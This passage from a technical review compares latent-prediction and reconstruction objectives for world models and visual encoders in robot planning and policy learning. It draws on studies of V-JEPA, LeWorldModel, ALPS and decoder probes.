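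Tang, Zhang and colleagues (November 2026) report the opposite result for a similar world model in *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models*. They freeze a vision-language-action model, a large pretrained network that turns camera images and an instruction into robot actions. They then train a small policy to correct its actions, using futures simulated by a latent world model. A separate network estimates from the latent state whether the robot has succeeded, and this estimate is the reward.

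Tang and colleagues' world model, like LeWorldModel, combines latent prediction with SIGReg. It also trains on its own forecasts, so that errors build up less over long sequences, and has a decoder that turns forecast latent states into images. On LIBERO Long, a set of robot tasks with several stages, the frozen network succeeded in 52.0% of trials alone and 71.2% with the corrections. The policy improved less when they removed the image loss. They report no measure of spread for their main results, so it is hard to judge how much of a difference between versions is due to chance. They also report 61.4% for a version labelled "LeWM", but that version trained with an image decoder too, so it can't be used to judge the effect of removing one.

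| | Maes and colleagues | Tang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Use of the world model | Search for actions that reach a goal image | Practice for a policy |
| Task | Pushing one block | Robot tasks with several stages |
| Training data | 20,000 expert recordings | 200 noisy recordings per task |
| Added distractors or shrunken objects | None | None |
| Rewards while the encoder trains | None | None |
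| Image loss | Reconstruction | Images decoded from forecast states |
| Version that did better | Without the decoder | With the decoder |

Tang and colleagues see no contradiction, arguing that planning often benefits from a compact state that leaves out unnecessary visual detail, while a policy may need richer information to choose actions and estimate their value in many different situations.

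Suppose a planner chooses the plan whose final latent state is closest to that of the goal image. The latent state has one entry for a block's position and one for the robot arm's, and only the block matters. One plan puts the block in the right place but leaves the arm 2 units off. Another puts the arm in the right place but leaves the block 1 unit short. The squared distances are 4 and 1, so the planner chooses the second plan and fails. If the encoder shrinks the arm's entry to 40% of its size, the first plan's squared distance falls to 0.64 and the planner chooses correctly. Unlike a planner that uses the raw distance, a policy network can learn to give the arm's entry little weight.

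Only detail that responds to actions causes this problem. For pure noise, such as our flickering screen, a good predictor forecasts the same average whatever the robot does. The noise therefore adds the same amount to every plan's distance and doesn't change their ranking.

The explanation is therefore plausible for this kind of planner, but the Dreamer results are evidence against extending it to policies in general. R2-Dreamer, Dreamer-CDP and NE-Dreamer all train policies on imagined futures without a decoder, and on most tests they do about as well as Dreamer or better. Their advantage may be that rewards train their world models. Consistent with this, Hauri and Zenke's agent did worse when rewards stopped training its world model. Tang and colleagues, by contrast, train the success judge only after the world model, so information about success does not shape the encoder. If latent prediction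 drops a detail that distinguishes a firm grip from a loose one, nothing later can restore it, whereas an image loss might have kept it.

Other explanations are possible. A robot's workspace stays almost the same throughout a recording, and the moving-dot experiments showed that JEPAs can fill their state with a fixed background. An image loss may have kept the moving objects in the state here too. Two hundred recordings per task may also be too few for latent prediction alone. The two studies also use different image losses. Tang and colleagues decode forecasts of later frames, which this report calls observation-space prediction, so their experiment doesn't show that reconstructing the current frame would help. In both studies, the version that performed best was the one the researchers had built their method around.

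The most direct test would be to train world models with and without a decoder on the same recordings, several times each, and use every model for both planning and policy learning. If Tang and colleagues are right, the decoder should help the policy and hurt the planner on the same task. If it instead helps both the policy and the planner on the robot tasks and hurts both on block pushing, the task or the data must explain the difference. Repeating the experiment with different numbers of recordings would show whether the decoder mainly makes up for a lack of data.

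A second test would compare encoders trained with and without success labels. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* has a suitable design, in which rewards can train a separate predictor and policy without changing the world model. Under that restriction, it compares Dreamer's reconstruction loss with two decoder-free losses. If the decoder no longer benefits the robot policy once success labels also train the encoder, missing task information explains the earlier benefit better than a general need for richer states.

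To test the planner separately, researchers could keep the world model trained with reconstruction but replace the raw distance to the goal with a learned distance that weights each entry of the state by how much it matters. If planning success rose from 86% to about 96%, that would mean the extra detail had hurt planning through the distance measure, and that a state detailed enough for a policy could also work for a planner.

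## Evidence from video and robot models

Most of the world models compared so far are small and learn from simulated scenes. Large encoders learn from as much as a million hours of internet video, and robotics researchers often use them with their weights frozen. Published encoders differ in training data, size and architecture as well as objective, so a performance gap between two of them is weak evidence about their objectives unless an experiment holds the other factors constant.

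### V-JEPA and intuitive physics

*Revisiting Feature Prediction for Learning Visual Representations from Video* (2024) introduced V-JEPA, which extends I-JEPA's latent prediction to video. Training hides the same large blocks of the picture in every frame of a clip, so the visible and hidden patches come from the same moments. Training therefore does not require V-JEPA to forecast later frames from earlier ones.

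Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, tested whether V-JEPA had nonetheless learned how objects behave. They adapted a method from research on infants, which uses pairs of nearly identical videos. In one video of each pair something impossible happens, such as a ball rolling behind a screen and never coming out. V-JEPA encodes the first frames and predicts the latent states of the later ones. The prediction error, which Garrido and colleagues call surprise, is:

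$$\lVert F(E(x_{\text{past}}))-\bar E(x)_{\text{future}}\rVert_1$$

A pair counts as correct if the model's average surprise is higher for the impossible video, so guessing scores 50%. V-JEPA scored 98% on IntPhys and 66% on GRASP, which both use simulated scenes, and 62% on InfLevel-lab, which uses real footage. VideoMAEv2, a masked autoencoder for video, scored only marginally above untrained networks on the same test, with errors measured in pixels. V-JEPA did well when an object vanished or changed shape, but scored close to chance on collisions and on objects passing through each other.

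Garrido and colleagues credit prediction in latent space for V-JEPA's performance on IntPhys, and some of their evidence supports this. V-JEPA still did well when they masked random patches instead of large blocks, which lowered its score by about 5 points. A version with 115 million parameters scored over 85%. Training did not need to include forecasting, because results seemed to get slightly worse when they added it by also hiding the last quarter of each clip.

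The training data mattered much more. V-JEPA scored almost at chance on IntPhys when it trained only on Something-Something v2, a collection of short clips of hands moving objects, but it did well when it trained on tutorial videos, even with only 128 hours of them. Changing the data can remove nearly the whole effect even when the objective stays the same. VideoMAEv2 and V-JEPA trained on different data, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the objective.

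Measuring surprise in pixels can also give the wrong answer even when a model correctly predicts that an object will reappear. Suppose a white ball one pixel wide is due to reappear on a black background, and the model predicts that it is equally likely to be in any of four neighbouring pixels. The forecast with the lowest expected squared error gives each of the four a brightness of 0.25. If the ball reappears in one of them, the absolute error is $0.75+3\times0.25=1.5$. If it has vanished, the error is only $4\times0.25=1$, so the impossible video is scored as less surprising. A latent state can avoid this if one of its entries records that a ball is present, wherever it is. The low scores of VideoMAEv2 are therefore good evidence about its pixel forecasts, but weaker evidence about what its encoder keeps.

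### V-JEPA 2 and fine spatial detail

*V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) scaled the method up to a billion parameters and more than a million hours of video. The objective stayed the same, but more data, a larger network, longer training, and longer, higher-resolution clips together raised average accuracy on six classification tests by 4 points, to 88.2%. A gap of a few points between two published encoders may therefore have nothing to do with their objectives. Assran and colleagues also warn that encoders trained on different data are not directly comparable.

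For robot control, they froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of robot video, using the robot's movements as the actions. Like LeWorldModel's planner, this one searches for actions that lead towards a goal image. In ten trials per task, the model picked up and placed a cup 80% of the time and a box 50% of the time. Cosmos, a video generator that works in the latent space of an autoencoder, was trained on the same robot dataset but never succeeded at either task.

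This gap is partly due to speed. Cosmos took four minutes to choose each action, compared with 16 seconds for V-JEPA 2, even though the planner tried only a tenth as many candidates with Cosmos. A faster video generator might do better with the same latent states. When the task was only to grasp the box, which requires opening the gripper to the right width, both models succeeded in 20% of trials.

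One plausible reason for V-JEPA 2's weakness in fine spatial detail is that its loss covers only the hidden patches. The latent vector of a visible patch does not have to describe that patch, as long as the visible vectors together let the predictor fill in the rest. Mur-Labadia, Muckley and colleagues (2026), in *V-JEPA 2.1*, therefore added a loss on the visible patches. *Human-JEPA* (2026), which builds on this method, gives a formula for the combined loss. Slightly simplified, it is:

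$$\lVert \hat z_{\text{hidden}}-\bar E(x)_{\text{hidden}}\rVert_1+\lambda\,\lVert \hat z_{\text{visible}}-\bar E(x)_{\text{visible}}\rVert_1$$

The second term trains the model to reproduce the representation of something the encoder has already seen. This is a kind of reconstruction in latent space, so it can improve spatial detail without making the model reconstruct every pixel. V-JEPA 2.1 raised the success rate for grasping with a real robot by 20 points over the earlier model. Mur-Labadia and colleagues also applied the loss at several layers of the encoder and increased the scale of training, so the new term may explain only part of the gain.

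In *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling*, Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues (2026) controlled for more of these differences by comparing four encoders of the same size and training the same kind of probe on each. The encoders were V-JEPA 2 and 2.1, which learn without reconstructing pixels; VideoMAEv2; and VideoPrism, which learns from matching videos to text and from masked prediction. The V-JEPA models were better at recognising actions in corrupted or partly hidden video. They also did better than VideoMAEv2 at identifying pretended actions, such as a hand that closes without gripping anything.

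The differences were larger in planning. With the same predictor and planner on each frozen encoder, both V-JEPA models completed nearly all episodes of two simulated robot tasks, while VideoPrism and VideoMAEv2 failed most of them. When the images were corrupted or partly covered, V-JEPA 2.1 completed 83 of 180 episodes, VideoPrism completed 12 and VideoMAEv2 completed one. The amount of training data probably doesn't explain the overall pattern, because the original V-JEPA closely matched V-JEPA 2 in the probe tests after training on about a tenth as much data. But the model families also differed in the kind of video, the image resolution and the clip length.

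Alrasheed and colleagues also played videos backwards. The V-JEPA models were the most likely to switch to the opposite action, for example from pushing to pulling. They attribute this to V-JEPA learning by predicting future patches from earlier ones. That explanation conflicts with Garrido and colleagues' account of the training, in which the hidden blocks last for the whole clip and the model never has to predict the future from the past alone. The sensitivity to direction seems real, but it needs another explanation.

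In *Rethinking JEPA*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) first train a teacher to predict pixels, then freeze it and train a second encoder to predict the teacher's latent states. The second encoder outperformed V-JEPA 2 in tests with frozen encoders. An encoder trained on pixels can therefore provide very good targets for latent prediction, so it probably keeps more useful information than its own probe scores indicate.

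### Six latent spaces under one world model

*Reconstruction or Semantics?* (Nilaksh, Jha and colleagues, 2026) compared six latent spaces for robot world models by training the same type of diffusion model on about 60,000 recordings of a robot arm. The models differed only in the frozen encoder and the parts that connect it to the diffusion model and turn latent states back into images.

Three of the encoders are autoencoders. The other three, which Nilaksh and colleagues call semantic, are V-JEPA 2.1, Web-DINO (a relative of DINOv2) and SigLIP 2 (which learns to match images with text). Only V-JEPA 2.1 learned by predicting hidden parts of videos, so the study compares reconstruction with several other objectives rather than with forecasting alone.

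They tested the latent states for information about actions by training a network to infer the robot's movement from them and measuring the correlation between inferred and true movements. They tested for information about task success by training a classifier to predict from the latent states whether the robot had followed its instruction. They also ran OpenVLA, an existing robot policy, inside each world model and used two vision-language models to assess from the generated video whether it had succeeded.

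| Encoder | Action recovery, real frames | Action recovery, forecast frames | Accuracy in judging success, real frames | Policy success inside the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3 autoencoder | 0.51 | 0.48 | 83.5% | 16.9% |
| VA-VAE | 0.55 | 0.55 | 86.8% | 17.5% |
| Cosmos autoencoder | 0.63 | 0.58 | 85.1% | 24.4% |
| V-JEPA 2.1 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 90.5% | 34.4% |
| Web-DINO | 0.82 | 0.73 | 90.6% | 21.2% |
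| SigLIP 2 | 0.77 | 0.70 | 90.3% | 32.5% |

The actions were clearly easier to recover from the semantic encoders. Web-DINO almost matched V-JEPA 2.1 on real frames, so an encoder can make a robot's actions easy to recover without learning from video. The semantic encoders' advantage was smaller for sequences of four actions, where VA-VAE reached 0.74 and SigLIP 2 0.79.

On real frames, the autoencoders kept most of the information about success, but the world models lost more of it when forecasting. On forecast latent states, the classifier was right at most 74.4% of the time with an autoencoder and between 78.8% and 82.3% of the time with a semantic encoder. Always guessing the most common class would be right about 67% of the time.

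The policy results are harder to interpret, because a policy that often succeeds inside a world model is evidence of a good model only if the policy would also succeed in the real world. In a model where every grasp worked, a grasping policy would get a perfect score even if many of its grasps would fail on a real robot. The October 2026 study of predictable video latents avoided this problem by comparing simulated success rates with those of real robots.

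Which encoder gave better video depended on the size of the diffusion model. With a small diffusion model, V-JEPA 2.1 had an FVD of 5.5, against 6.8 for the Stable Diffusion 3 autoencoder (lower is better). With a large one, the autoencoder's FVD fell to 3.5 while V-JEPA 2.1 stayed at 5.4. The gap in the policy's success rates also narrowed, but actions were still harder to recover from the autoencoder's latent states. Extra capacity can therefore make up for latent states that are hard to forecast, at least for visual quality.

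World models built on autoencoders tended to draw the wrong objects in otherwise coherent-looking scenes, while those built on semantic encoders usually followed the task but got geometry and contact wrong. For example, the V-JEPA 2.1 model did not open a drawer far enough. This fits with its success on pretended actions, because recognising that a hand has gripped something requires less precision than drawing where the drawer should stop.

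The semantic encoders' advantage comes partly from their larger latent states, which have 1,024 or 1,152 numbers at each location, compared with 16 or 32 for the autoencoders. Nilaksh and colleagues compressed the semantic latent states to 96 numbers per location, then measured how accurately a planner could recover a real sequence of four actions from its outcome. Compression raised V-JEPA 2.1's error from 0.42 to 0.55, no better than VA-VAE's 0.54. However, it did not lower the policy's success rate, so size cannot explain the whole advantage.

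### ALPS with and without reconstruction

A better test of reconstruction is to train the same network on the same data with and without it. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPS*, did this in October 2026 for an encoder that learns from still images and text. The first stage of training has four objectives:

- Contrastive alignment matches each image with its own captions among captions of other images.
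- Captioning generates a long description from the latent state.
- Reconstruction reproduces the image's pixels.
- Dense correspondence matches patches that show the same spot in two crops of an image.

In the second stage, Liu and colleagues freeze a copy of the encoder as a teacher. The encoder then receives an altered crop of an image and learns to predict the teacher's latent states for a clean crop of the same image, wherever the two overlap. Because the teacher is frozen, an encoder that gives the same output for every input cannot reach zero loss. Neither stage trains the encoder to forecast future states.

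The test for physical information uses videos of a simulated robot arm. A small network takes the frozen latent states of the last 16 frames and estimates the 3D positions of the movable objects. In two further tests, it also receives the robot's next actions and predicts where the objects will be one or three seconds later. The state error is the average position error over all three tests, relative to that of an encoder trained with all four objectives in the first stage.

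Each version in the comparison got a tenth of the usual first-stage training, followed by the second stage. To measure image error, Liu and colleagues then trained a separate decoder on the frozen latent states.

| First-stage objectives | State error, after stage 1 | State error, after stage 2 | Image error, after stage 1 | Image error, after stage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 1.000 | 0.864 | 0.113 | 0.116 |
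| Without reconstruction | 0.915 | 0.748 | 0.194 | 0.196 |
| Without captioning | 0.957 | 0.774 | 0.112 | 0.116 |
| Without dense correspondence | 1.008 | 0.866 | 0.113 | 0.116 |
| Contrastive alignment only | 1.033 | 0.870 | 0.200 | 0.205 |

Dropping reconstruction lowered the state error by 8.5% after the first stage and by 13% after the second, but raised the image error by about 70% at both stages. After the second stage, the state error fell most, by 23%, for predictions three seconds ahead. LeWorldModel reports an effect in the same direction on a block-pushing task, where adding a reconstruction loss lowered planning success.

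But dropping captioning helped almost as much, with a 10% reduction after the second stage. The encoder trained with contrastive alignment alone, which also has no reconstruction loss, had a slightly higher state error than the encoder trained with all four objectives. So reconstruction does not seem uniquely harmful. More likely, the objectives compete for the encoder's limited capacity, an explanation Liu and colleagues also favour. A larger encoder or longer training might reduce the conflict.

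Liu and colleagues kept all four objectives in the final encoder because they also wanted to turn its latent states into pictures. With full training, it matched the state error of a V-JEPA 2 encoder 3.5 times its size. ALPS was better than V-JEPA 2 at predicting where objects would be three seconds later, though worse at locating them in the present. An encoder trained only on still images can therefore support forecasts of motion when a later network receives several frames and the robot's actions.

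A low state error does not guarantee a good policy. With the same text encoder for instructions, policies trained on ALPS succeeded in 83.4% of simulated robot trials, those trained on SigLIP 2 in 81.4%, and those trained on DINOv3 in 79.0%. SigLIP 2 did better than DINOv3 even though its state error was a third higher.

### Decoders trained afterwards

A decoder trained on a frozen encoder works like a linear probe, but it predicts the whole picture. It cannot change the latent state, so researchers can use it on a JEPA without turning the model into an autoencoder. For each of their encoders, Liu and colleagues trained the same small decoder on 19,000 photographs and tested it on 1,000 others. State errors in this table are relative to the fully trained first stage of ALPS, so they are not comparable with those above.

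| Encoder | Main training objective | State error | Image error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masked autoencoder | Reconstruct hidden patches | 0.990 | 0.109 |
| ALPS | Four objectives, then latent prediction | 0.829 | 0.120 |
| V-JEPA 2 | Predict latent states of hidden video patches | 0.829 | 0.173 |
| DINOv2 | Match latent states of altered views | 0.942 | 0.248 |
| SigLIP 2 | Match images with text | 1.160 | 0.264 |

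V-JEPA 2 was not trained to reconstruct pixels, but images decoded from its latent states were better than those decoded from the latent states of DINOv2 or SigLIP 2. V-JEPA 2 evidently keeps a good deal of information about appearance as well as motion. Images decoded from the masked autoencoder were much better than those from V-JEPA 2, but the masked autoencoder was worse at locating objects.

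If the decoder correctly reproduces a feature of new images that it could not have guessed from the rest of the scene, the latent state must contain information about that feature. The latent state may also contain information that does not appear in the decoded image.

Recording the white ball's exact position in a frame of 64 by 64 pixels takes 12 bits. If the latent state holds only 10 of those bits, it narrows the position to a 2 by 2 block of pixels. A decoder trained on squared error then draws all four pixels grey, at a quarter of the ball's brightness. One trained on absolute error draws no ball, because each of the four pixels is more likely to be black than white. Yet a probe that outputs the centre of the block is only about 0.7 pixels off.

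The decoder may also be too weak to use the information in the latent state. When Liu and colleagues switched to a stronger decoder without changing the latent states, image error fell from 0.120 to 0.107 for ALPS and from 0.161 to 0.141 for C-RADIOv3, another encoder. The switch also reversed the two encoders' ranking on a perceptual measure of image quality.

Sharp pictures can mislead in the opposite way, because a large generative decoder can draw plausible texture learned from its training images, whether or not the latent state records it. Liu and colleagues used a small decoder partly for this reason, though it still relies on a pretrained image autoencoder. A simple check is to change one feature of the scene, such as the ball's position, and see whether the decoded picture changes with it.

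Decoders can also show what a world model predicts. For the block-pushing task, Liu and colleagues trained a decoder on real frames, then applied it to latent states forecast five steps ahead. Across the five encoders they compared this way, those that yielded more accurate pictures also yielded more accurate block positions, as measured by a separate probe. The scene is plain and the block is large, so the block's position strongly affects the picture. For a small ball in front of a detailed background, ranking the encoders by picture accuracy could easily give a different order from ranking them by position accuracy.
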